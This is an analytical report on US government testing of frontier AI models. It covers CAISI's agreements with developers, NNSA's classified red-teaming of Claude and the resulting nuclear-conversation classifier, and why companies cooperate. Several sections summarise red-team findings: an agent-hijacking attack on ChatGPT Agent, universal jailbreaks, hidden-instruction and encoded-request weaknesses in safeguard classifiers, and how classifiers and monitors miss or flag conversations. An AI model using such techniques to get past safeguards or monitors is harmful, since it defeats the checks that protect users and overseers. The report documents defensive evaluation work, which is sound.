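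In 2024 NIST wrote mainly about safety and research across a range of risks. In 2026 it wrote about national security, information-sharing and the state of international competition. It also said that the agreements support testing in classified environments, which the 2024 announcement had not mentioned. Some of this may be a new administration's choice of words, but the provision for classified work is a substantive change because it allows the NSA and NNSA to use their classified knowledge in tests under the same agreement that governs CAISI's unclassified work.

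The British partner is also missing from the announcement. In 2024 the institute planned to give its feedback "in close collaboration" with Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration later asked developers not to share new models with the British before release. It has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October 2026 cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can therefore use both governments' testers again.

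The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since August 2024. NIST didn't say how many different models this total covers, or how many of the evaluations involved specialists from outside CAISI. The total is good evidence that the office is busy, but little help in judging how much expertise the agencies are pooling.

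Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its web page about the agreements, as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 May. The old link first produced an error message and then led to CAISI's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions about the removal. The deletion probably didn't mean that the agreements had ended, since CAISI's testing continued.

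### From delivery to feedback

No public document describes the whole process for a single model, so outsiders have to infer it from the 2024 memorandum and the 2026 announcement. After signing an agreement, the company gives CAISI access to a model, often a version with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST doesn't specify how the company provides this access. The company could keep the model on its own servers and let testers use it remotely, or put a copy on a government system.

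With remote access, the company keeps control of its model, but the testers' questions pass through the company's computers, which is a serious problem if the questions are classified. Putting a copy on a government system keeps the questions secret, but the company has to trust the government to protect the model. Classified testing therefore probably needs a copy inside an approved system, which is how NNSA tested Claude.

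CAISI is looking for ways to make this choice less stark. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations. Such methods could in principle let an agency run secret questions on a company's secret model without either seeing what the other has. CAISI is still researching them, and no agency has said it would trust them with nuclear secrets.

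Once CAISI has access, its staff can begin testing, and specialists from other agencies may join them. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that TRAINS evaluates the models and is designed to respond rapidly. NIST says more cautiously that CAISI conducts the evaluations, that evaluators from across the government "may participate", and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI may therefore test some models with little or no help from the intelligence and weapons agencies.

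If specialists need to use classified information, the work moves to a secure setting, and the results may be classified too. If they are, someone has to turn them into advice that the company's staff can lawfully read. For example, a tester might be able to tell a developer that its safeguards fail on a certain kind of question without explaining which of the model's answers were correct. A vaguer warning protects classified information better but gives the developer's engineers less to work with.

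Biden's memorandum required the institute to tell developers, before release, about any risks found in its early tests and suitable ways to reduce them. If another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally pass that finding to the developer. The 2026 announcement mentions feedback but sets no deadline for it.

Companies' publications show little sign of this feedback. Transformer noted that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less or reported its findings privately. An agency that works with classified information has reason to prefer private reports, so the cards are weak evidence about the quality of its testing.

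### One civilian contact point

NIST says the Commerce Secretary has designated CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing, research and best practices in commercial AI. Without a single main contact, a developer might have to negotiate separately with the NSA, the Energy Department and Homeland Security, each with its own lawyers and security rules. It might also have to supply several copies of an unreleased model, which would increase the risk of a leak. If two agencies disagreed about a result, the developer would have to decide which to believe.

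It probably also helps that the contact is civilian. NIST has spent more than a century developing measurements and standards, and it has no power to punish a company for a bad result. Employees and foreign customers who would dislike a direct arrangement with an intelligence agency may accept one with a standards office. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the institute's prominent role in Biden's memorandum, according to Parrish and colleagues. This suggests the industry liked having a single contact, although it doesn't show why particular developers signed.

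But CAISI has never been the only channel between the agencies and AI companies. Biden let agencies run their own tests of models they were considering buying. By May 2026 the Defense Department had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks. In a June memorandum, Trump told the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' AI from theft and other threats. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. The agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable".

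A developer could therefore get the NSA's expertise without going through CAISI. This might be quicker, and more useful to a company worried about spies. But if the NSA and CAISI red-team the same model under separate arrangements, the company loses much of the benefit of having a single contact, and the agencies may not see each other's results.

### Why agencies may still guard their information

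The need-to-know rule limits sharing even between officials, so a CAISI employee with the right clearance still can't see everything the NSA or NNSA knows. Specialists at those agencies can partly work around this limit by doing the classified part of a test themselves and giving their CAISI colleagues only a conclusion. CAISI then has to take the conclusion largely on trust, much as a developer does.

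An agency may also have its own uses for what it learns. The NSA both collects foreign intelligence and defends networks, and a software flaw that a model discovers could be useful for either job. The two jobs would conflict if the NSA wanted to use the flaw to collect intelligence, because it would then have a reason not to describe the flaw to a taskforce with members from more than ten agencies. There is no public evidence that this has happened in a model test.

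In June 2026 Trump assigned the new classified cyber benchmarking to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, although the NSA and CISA already belonged to CAISI's taskforce. In a letter later that month, prompted by the reported halt to CAISI's publications, Senator Budd also asked the White House to let CAISI work with other agencies on their AI missions. His office praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and described CAISI's team as a trusted resource for AI companies. It argued that letting the two work together would help private developers.

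CAISI is also in a weak position to insist on cooperation. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and reported that its British counterpart had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Congress had not written CAISI's responsibilities into law. The office had three heads between April and July. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left after four days. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. An agency may prefer not to share a secret until it knows who will be running the office.

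### What is not public

NIST's announcements include no charter for the taskforce, so outsiders don't know whether members vote, whether one agency can block a finding, or who settles a disagreement about how dangerous a model is. The announcements also include no budget or staff numbers, and CAISI's $15 million is a poor estimate of what TRAINS costs, because CAISI does other work and the member agencies lend their own people and facilities.

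The missing terms of the company agreements matter more, because they would show how much a company gives up in return for the agencies' help. The public summaries don't say how long before release a company must provide a model, whether it must provide every major model, or how long the government may keep a copy. They also don't say whether the NSA or the Energy Department may use what it learns from a test for its own purposes.

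Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, since a detailed test result could show an attacker what to ask. But a charter or a list of member agencies would reveal very little about weapons. The newer cyber programme is no more open. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

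## How did a nuclear weapons agency test a private company's model?

NNSA's work with Anthropic is the one exchange of classified expertise that outsiders can follow from the first test to a finished product. NNSA specialists spent about a year questioning Claude on a top secret system and then helped Anthropic build a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and published figures on how well it worked. Neither organisation has published what the specialists found when they tested Claude itself.

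### When the work began

Anthropic has given two starting dates for its work with NNSA. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic dated the formal partnership to February 2024. In an earlier post about an event at the national laboratories, it wrote that in April 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with NNSA on evaluating a model in a top secret environment. Axios also reported that the red-teaming started in April. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it wrote that the partnership began "last April", which readers could easily misread as April 2025.

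The dates are consistent if the two organisations signed an agreement in February and started testing in April. Neither has described that sequence, but someone first had to set up Claude on a system approved for classified information, which probably took some weeks.

On either date, the work began at least six months before President Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, so he was partly ordering NNSA to do what it was already doing. By the April 2025 deadline he set for a first nuclear evaluation, the agency had been testing Claude for a year.

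### What the testers did

The pilot with Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to run until February 2025, but Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations.

The main aim was to find out whether people could misuse Claude to develop weapons. But Anthropic wrote that the evaluation also covered how language models might help address nuclear risks, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. NNSA was therefore assessing Claude both as a possible danger and as a possible tool. The first requires looking for the worst answer a determined user could get, while the second requires checking whether Claude's ordinary answers are reliable.

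The testing required a top secret system partly because a tester's questions can be as sensitive as the model's answers. An expert's question about a weapon may reveal which step is hard, or which of two published accounts the expert takes seriously.

Anthropic learned fairly little in return. According to the May 2025 card, NNSA protects sensitive nuclear information by giving the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". If NNSA put the same questions to a new model and the last one, Anthropic might learn from the metrics that the new model is more worrying, but it wouldn't learn which answers raised the concern. Its engineers would have to rely on the guidance for that, and Anthropic has published no example of it.

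Anthropic doesn't run its own nuclear tests. In the same card, it said it relied on partners for chemical, radiological and nuclear assessments. It named the British and American AI institutes for chemical risks, and only NNSA for nuclear and radiological risks. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has about twelve pages on biological tests, with thresholds and scores, but only one paragraph on nuclear risk. That paragraph is almost word for word the one from May 2025.

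Anthropic also wrote in both cards that it doesn't publish NNSA's results, so the public doesn't know whether Claude ever gave the testers anything dangerous, or whether later models did worse than earlier ones. Nor did Anthropic confirm in the cards that NNSA tested the particular models they describe, only that the partnership exists to evaluate "our AI models".

This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the tests affected any release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It released the model under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its published reasons for doing so were all about biology. NNSA's findings may have been reassuring, or they may have mattered little compared with the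 biological evidence. In either case, Anthropic made the decision itself. For Opus 4.6, its chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy decided which protections the model needed.

Anthropic also hasn't said whether it gave NNSA a version of Claude with the safeguards removed. It uses such a version in its own weapons tests when one is available. If NNSA didn't get one, it may have learned little about what Claude knew.

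### How they built the classifier

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to work on a way of spotting dangerous conversations. They must have started by the spring of 2025, because Anthropic mentioned the joint development of safety measures in its May card. It announced the classifier on 21 August. The classifier works rather like an email spam filter, except that it looks for conversations about building nuclear weapons. Anthropic's announcement describes these steps:

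1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators. These are signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.
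3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign.
4. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined its approach using NNSA's feedback, and the two organisations repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic put the classifier to work on a percentage of Claude's real traffic.

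Anthropic found the technical work easier than getting a security agency and a private company to check each other's work. NNSA could not show Anthropic the classified information behind its indicators, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The artificial prompts let NNSA see how the classifier behaved without reading those conversations, and Anthropic could get NNSA's expert verdict without seeing the classified information.

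The approach probably also avoided some of the legal trouble that stops a company from writing its own nuclear answer key. When NNSA agrees that a prompt is concerning, it confirms only that somebody seems to be asking about a weapon, not that any technical claim in the prompt is correct. A person can recognise a request for a bomb design without knowing the right design. The classifier's main limitation is therefore that it can flag a worrying conversation but can't show whether Claude's answer would have worked.

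The artificial prompts were also limited. Anthropic generated them from examples NNSA had supplied, so they mostly represent ways of asking that NNSA's staff had thought of. A real user might be vaguer or more devious, or might spread a question over several innocent-looking conversations.

### What the test figures show

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts in the test and missed the other 5.2%. It labelled no benign prompts as concerning, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Axios originally reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but later corrected the story.

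These percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so if *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the error rate for the whole test is 0.052 × *p*. That rate was 3.8%, so *p* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 0.73. In a set of 300 prompts, roughly 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. That fits the reported 96.2% accuracy, which no whole number of errors in exactly 300 prompts would give. The smallest set that fits has between 312 and 320 prompts, 12 of them missed. Of the total, 229 to 233 would have been concerning and 79 to 91 benign.

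The perfect record on benign prompts therefore consists of about 80 correct answers. Under a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, if an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 81 benign prompts, that is about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still get through 81 of them without a mistake about one time in twenty. The rule assumes that the prompts are independent, and prompts generated from the same few examples may be quite alike, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

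Anthropic wrote that the results suggested the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". The test was too small to support even this tentative claim. Anthropic would have needed about 300 benign prompts without an error to show that the false-positive rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it was below 0.1%.

The detection rate is more certain because the test included a much larger number of concerning prompts. With 12 missed out of about 231, the true miss rate is probably between 3% and 9%. That is a good result for a first version if real attackers write like the artificial ones.

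The overall accuracy of 96%, which most of the news coverage led with, is the least informative number because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A useless classifier that labelled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73% on this test. One that labelled every prompt as benign would score almost 100% on real traffic, where almost nobody is trying to build a bomb.

Anthropic may also have tested the classifier on prompts it had already used to improve it. It describes repeated rounds of testing and refinement but doesn't mention holding back a separate set of prompts for a final test, and Axios reported that it used the artificial prompts for both training and testing. If so, the figures somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. Anthropic did call the testing preliminary.

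### Why false alarms matter when misuse is rare

Suppose that Claude's users have 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects and that 10 of them are concerning. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic itself describes nuclear conversations as rare, and genuine attempts to design a weapon must be much rarer still. A classifier with the published detection rate would catch nine or ten of the 10. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate:

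| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100 | about 1 in 12 |
| 1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3.7% | about 3,700 | about 1 in 400 |

Anthropic's test is consistent with every row of this table. Even at 1%, someone would have to review about 100 harmless conversations to find each dangerous one.

The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic put it on real traffic. News from the Middle East had led many people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about these events. Anthropic has a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With the added context, it correctly identified these conversations as discussions of current affairs.

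A second stage like this can make a classifier with a mediocre false-positive rate usable. If the summaries cleared 99% of 1,000 false alarms, Anthropic's staff would have to read only the other 10, along with the genuine cases. The summaries might also clear a genuine case by mistake, and Anthropic hasn't published error rates for this stage or for the two stages combined.

The second stage helps less if the classifier blocks conversations instead of marking them for review. If it blocks a student's question about reactor physics, the student has already gone without an answer by the time anyone reviews it. Salem (2025) reported in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* that Anthropic was working on blocking concerning conversations. But in its announcement, Anthropic describes only monitoring and calls the classifier an experimental addition to its safeguards.

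Anthropic also ran the classifier on only part of its traffic and didn't disclose the percentage. If it was 10%, the classifier would have seen only one of the 10 concerning conversations in the example, though someone who kept coming back would be more likely to be caught.

In one success that Anthropic reported, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that the company's own red-teamers had sent Claude as part of their routine work, without knowing that the classifier was running. This shows that the classifier was working on live traffic, which the artificial test could not show. But the red-teamers were trying to sound dangerous, so they were probably easier to spot than a careful proliferator. Anthropic described no case in which the classifier caught a real user trying to develop a weapon. Nobody may have tried, or Anthropic may have kept quiet about it.

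### Was the nuclear work worth doing?

Heidy Khlaaf's objection, that a model which never had access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal, also affects what NNSA's tests can prove. If NNSA's specialists got nothing dangerous out of Claude 3 Sonnet, the reason might be that its safeguards were good, that the testers asked the wrong questions, or that Claude had no dangerous information to reveal. In the last case, Anthropic would learn very little about how its safeguards would hold up in a model that did have such information.

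This objection applies less to the classifier than to the red-teaming. The classifier depends mainly on what suspicious questions look like, which NNSA's staff can know no matter how poor Claude's answers were. It might also remain useful as Claude improves, if people keep asking similar questions.

NNSA and Anthropic have both defended the work in public, though not in direct reply to Khlaaf. In statements to Axios in 2024, Anthropic's Marina Favaro said the work would help developers build stronger safeguards, and NNSA's Wendin Smith said there was a national security imperative to test whether AI could generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic later argued that developers need to closely monitor dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable. This is the best answer to Khlaaf because it holds even if Claude isn't dangerous yet. A monitoring tool is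 fairly cheap, and it's better to have one before a model can piece together dangerous information.

It is unclear how much the classifier benefited from classified knowledge. NNSA had to leave its secrets out of the indicators, or at least any that Anthropic's staff could not lawfully see, and university experts on non-proliferation might have written a similar list from public sources. Anthropic could test this by building a second classifier from such a list and asking NNSA to grade both on the same prompts, but it has published no such comparison. Without one, it is hard to tell whether NNSA contributed rare knowledge or mainly a competent second opinion with official endorsement. The year of red-teaming gives some reason to expect that rare knowledge mattered, because NNSA's staff had seen how Claude responded to their questions, and outside experts could not have tested it with classified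 ones.

The classifier may also be designed to detect the wrong threats. The experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted worried most about theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. Anthropic describes the indicators as signs of weapons development, and lists nuclear energy among the harmless subjects. Questions from somebody planning to attack a power station might read much like questions from somebody interested in nuclear energy. Salem reported that the work was also meant to keep people from learning how to build a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention this.

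### Did other developers follow?

Anthropic wanted the classifier to be a blueprint for the industry. The company promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced implementing it.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum's members are developing shared descriptions of nuclear threats, evaluations and safeguards with outside experts. The only news item listed there is the Axios story about Anthropic's classifier. The forum publishes nuclear material only after expert review, because even a harmless paper could draw attention to a dangerous idea. Its members could therefore be using a similar classifier without disclosing it, though a company that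 had adopted an officially checked safeguard would have good reason to mention it.

OpenAI has the closest known relationship with the weapons laboratories after Anthropic. In January 2025 it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI said it would support the laboratories' nuclear security work, with selective review of each use and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. This is a rare public confirmation that a frontier developer employs cleared staff. But these researchers were to advise the laboratories on using AI, and OpenAI didn't say they would bring nuclear knowledge back to the company.

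Los Alamos National Laboratory later announced that Venado would move to a classified network. Scientists who use a model on secret problems will learn a good deal about what it knows, but this isn't a safety test unless somebody asks them to record what they learn and report it to the developer.

OpenAI's safety work with Los Alamos has been about biology. Before the 2025 agreement, the two had assessed whether advanced models could help create biological weapons. OpenAI expected this to lead to wider collaboration on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Eleven months after the agreement, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) announced a new memorandum with the department. The announcement covered scientific research, including fusion energy, and mentioned the biological evaluations but no nuclear safety tests. It was mainly about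 science, so OpenAI may have had such tests under way and left them out.

Google faces the same difficulty as Anthropic in judging nuclear risk. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes nuclear information among the severe risks the company tries to manage, but Google's staff have no more right to see Restricted Data than Anthropic's do. Since May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have had agreements with CAISI that allow classified testing, so NNSA could test their models without a separate partnership.

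The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) may already have tested models from companies other than Anthropic. In *AI*, a page about AI and national security, the Department of Energy says it leads the government's nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models through NNSA, but it names no developer. Anthropic is still the only company that has publicly described NNSA testing its models. It last did so in its February 2026 system card, before the government broke with the company that year.

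## Is expertise the reason developers agree to testing?

Expertise is probably only part of the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described real improvements from government testing, but nearly all of these improvements required skilled testers with unusual access to the companies' systems rather than classified knowledge. The timing of companies' agreements and Britain's loss of access in September 2026 suggest that other motives matter at least as much.

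### What OpenAI and Anthropic gained

On 12 September 2025 the two companies each published an account of their work with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Both wanted to keep these partners, so their general praise is weak evidence compared with the specific fixes they described.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out online tasks for its user. In some circumstances, the flaws would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

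The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025 its staff looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards that work on many requests, and they wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing parts of the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training some of its classifiers further. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off many warnings.

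Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives five examples of findings from tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the system Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks, but not the total number. The first was a weakness to hidden instructions, which Anthropic patched. The next two were weaknesses to encoded and otherwise disguised requests, and Anthropic improved its detection of these. The fourth was a universal jailbreak that escaped detection and led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards. The fifth was an automated tool that improved a weak attack until it worked, and Anthropic was still working on what the tool had found. Anthropic doesn't say which government found what, so its account is poor evidence of what CAISI alone contributed.

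### How much of this needed secrets?

None of these findings seems to have depended on classified information. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and OpenAI credited the team's mix of cybersecurity and machine learning skills. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also describes the team as experts in both fields. The British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI systems fail.

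The biological work is the most likely exception, because government scientists might know which answers are dangerous, but even there the companies had already decided what counted as dangerous, and the testers' job was to get past the safeguards. The British testers used OpenAI's definition of biological misuse, and OpenAI gave them its internal guidance on the subject. Anthropic likewise gave government testers its list of prohibited requests and its criteria for judging answers. In the nuclear classifier project, by contrast, NNSA supplied the signs of danger.

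The access that developers gave testers seems to have mattered more than the testers' classified knowledge. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. It also let the testers read the reasoning of its automated monitors, and switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. Anthropic provided models at every level of protection and let testers see its classifiers' scores as they worked. OpenAI acknowledged that a real attacker without this access would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures the testers found.

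A good private security team with the same access might have found many of these flaws. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as an outside tester alongside the two government institutes. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, some of it by outside partners. But a company may be more willing to show its unreleased safeguards to a government institute than to a commercial firm that also works for its competitors.

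Both companies credited the governments' national security expertise in general terms. Anthropic mentioned cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). Knowledge of real attackers may have helped the testers decide what to try first, but neither company gave an example of this.

The public record consists mostly of findings by skilled testers with deep access. The nuclear classifier is the main exception, and even there it is unclear how much the secrets contributed. The record is biased, though, because a company can describe a software flaw once it has fixed it, but can't describe a finding that contains Restricted Data. The September 2025 accounts therefore show that a developer can have a good technical reason to cooperate even if it never benefits from a secret, but they don't establish how valuable the secrets are.

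### Other reasons to cooperate

A developer may have gained something from testing but agreed to it for another reason. Five other reasons are obvious candidates, and each would leave somewhat different evidence than a desire for expertise would.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would favour it over a wish for expertise |
|---|---|
| Government contracts | Companies sign when they are seeking a government customer, and lose interest if the customer leaves. |
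| Reputation | Companies publicise the partnership but give the testers little access or time. |
| Influence over standards | Companies lobby for the same agency to test their competitors. |
| Protection from blame | Companies want a test on record before release, and an official verdict they can cite later. |
| Prospect of legislation | Cooperation grows when a binding law looks likely and shrinks when it doesn't. |

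#### Contracts

Anthropic provides the best test of the contracts explanation, because it kept cooperating after the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in September 2026 Anthropic let American organisations test its new Mythos 5.1 model. A company that cared only about military sales would have had little reason to do so. However, Anthropic may have cooperated in the hope of repairing its relationship with the government.

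OpenAI openly connects testing with customers. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that a federal testing framework would help get advanced tools to government, defenders of critical infrastructure, allies and other trusted partners. CAISI is also becoming more involved in federal purchasing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 it partnered with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to work out how to evaluate AI systems. If agencies started to buy only models that CAISI had tested, outsiders could no longer tell whether developers wanted the tests themselves or the contracts. CAISI hasn't announced such a rule.

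#### Reputation

OpenAI needed to repair its reputation when it first offered the US institute early access in the summer of 2024. Zhu, in *OpenAI collaborates with US AI Safety Institute for early safety testing*, reported that OpenAI had disbanded a team working on the control of superintelligent AI in May and that critics were accusing it of neglecting safety. Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, argued that an agency's approval would help OpenAI win trust, and that OpenAI wouldn't want competitors to get that approval first.

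Wanting a stamp of approval is a better explanation for why OpenAI signed than for what it did afterwards. A company that wanted only the stamp would not need to hand over models with their protections removed, or have its engineers meet the testers about once a week. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. It had also let NNSA test Claude for months before either organization discussed the work publicly.

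#### Standards

A company that only wants expertise has no particular reason to care who tests its competitors, but OpenAI does care. Lehane called for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems across the industry, through a stronger CAISI. Anthropic's 2025 account also encouraged more developers to work with the institutes. The first companies to cooperate have a good chance of seeing the rest of the industry adopt their methods, and OpenAI wrote that the experience helps governments develop best practices.

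Wanting to influence standards need not be cynical. A developer that thinks testing makes models safer would want other companies' models tested too, and one that bears the cost of testing would like its competitors to bear it as well. There is good evidence that OpenAI wants to influence standards, but it could also want the government's expertise.

#### Blame

Protection from blame looks like the weakest of the five explanations. A company worried about blame would care most about tests before release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but red-teamed the released version. OpenAI concluded that continuing work can be more valuable than one-off tests before a launch.

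The government also gives companies little legal protection. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A secret test could increase a company's legal exposure if it later emerged that the company had released the model despite the testers' warning of a danger. A developer might still benefit somewhat from telling a court that it had cooperated with the government.

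#### Legislation

MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) reports that the September 2025 accounts came out just as California's legislature was passing a bill that would require developers to disclose their safety testing practices. The bill may have influenced the publication date, but the companies had signed their agreements a year earlier.

The federal record is evidence against the idea that developers agree to testing to avoid strict regulation. The Straits Times noted that President Trump repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, so a strict federal law became less likely when he took office. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with CAISI anyway, and OpenAI expanded the work to cover the security of its agents.

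OpenAI now seems more interested in shaping a law than in avoiding one. It has written about working with Congress on mandatory national requirements. Lehane praised the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois but warned against a patchwork of rules. He wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, partly because those experts have "access to classified systems". Classified expertise therefore gives OpenAI a political argument for one federal tester instead of many state ones, whether or not it helps OpenAI's engineers.

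#### Pressure

Sixth, companies may cooperate because they fear what the government might otherwise do. Kelly reported that in June 2026 the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In July, CNBC's sources said that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use new frontier models and had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. All five companies had signed before these events, so the events can't explain the signatures, though they may explain much of the cooperation since.

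### Why did three companies wait until 2026?

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs. Google had no right to see nuclear secrets in either 2024 or 2026, and it was training frontier models throughout. If needing nuclear expertise were enough to make a company sign, Google would presumably have signed much earlier. Meta also has no right to see nuclear secrets, and it was not among the five companies that signed.

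The 2024 agreements don't fit the classified-expertise explanation well either. OpenAI and Anthropic signed them before the TRAINS Taskforce existed, and NIST promised feedback on possible safety improvements rather than classified testing. Anthropic was already working with NNSA separately, so it didn't need the institute's help to get access to classified nuclear expertise.

By May 2026, AI models had become much better at hacking, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview had shown a month earlier. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* linked the new agreements to this kind of progress and to competition from China. The best case for expertise as the motive is that a developer expecting its next model to match Mythos Preview would have had a new reason to want the NSA's knowledge of hostile states, and the 2026 agreements allow classified tests.

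The companies' military business had also grown, but its timing doesn't match the order in which they signed testing agreements. By July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their testing agreements most of a year earlier, while Google and xAI signed theirs about ten months after getting the contracts. Microsoft had sold software to the armed forces for decades.

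The Defense Department's agreements with eight companies to use AI on classified networks are closer in time to the May signings. A company that sells to classified customers needs cleared staff and approved computer systems, which also make classified tests much easier to arrange. The contracts may therefore have done more to make cooperation easier than to motivate it.

CAISI had also become a safer partner. It had survived the change of president and become the industry's main contact, so a large company that stayed out would have had to explain why. Three very different companies joined on the same day, which suggests a common cause, such as a push from the government, more than three separate conclusions about what each company lacked. But NIST called the agreements "expanded" collaborations, so some of the work may have started earlier, and NIST may have held several agreements to announce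 together.

Evidence from five companies and two signing dates is too limited to show conclusively why developers agree to testing. It suggests that nuclear secrets were probably not the main reason, but cyber expertise may have mattered in 2026.

### Britain has expertise but no legal power

Britain and the European Union are useful to compare because they have roughly opposite strengths. Britain's AI Security Institute has links to the security agencies but can't compel a company to share a model. The EU's AI Office can, but it has to find weapons expertise elsewhere.

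The AI Security Institute works closely with experts from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and from defence science agencies, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Public descriptions of these links are vague, and the factsheet doesn't say whether the experts give the institute's testers classified information. Britain has nuclear weapons, but Anthropic leaves testing its models for nuclear risks to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

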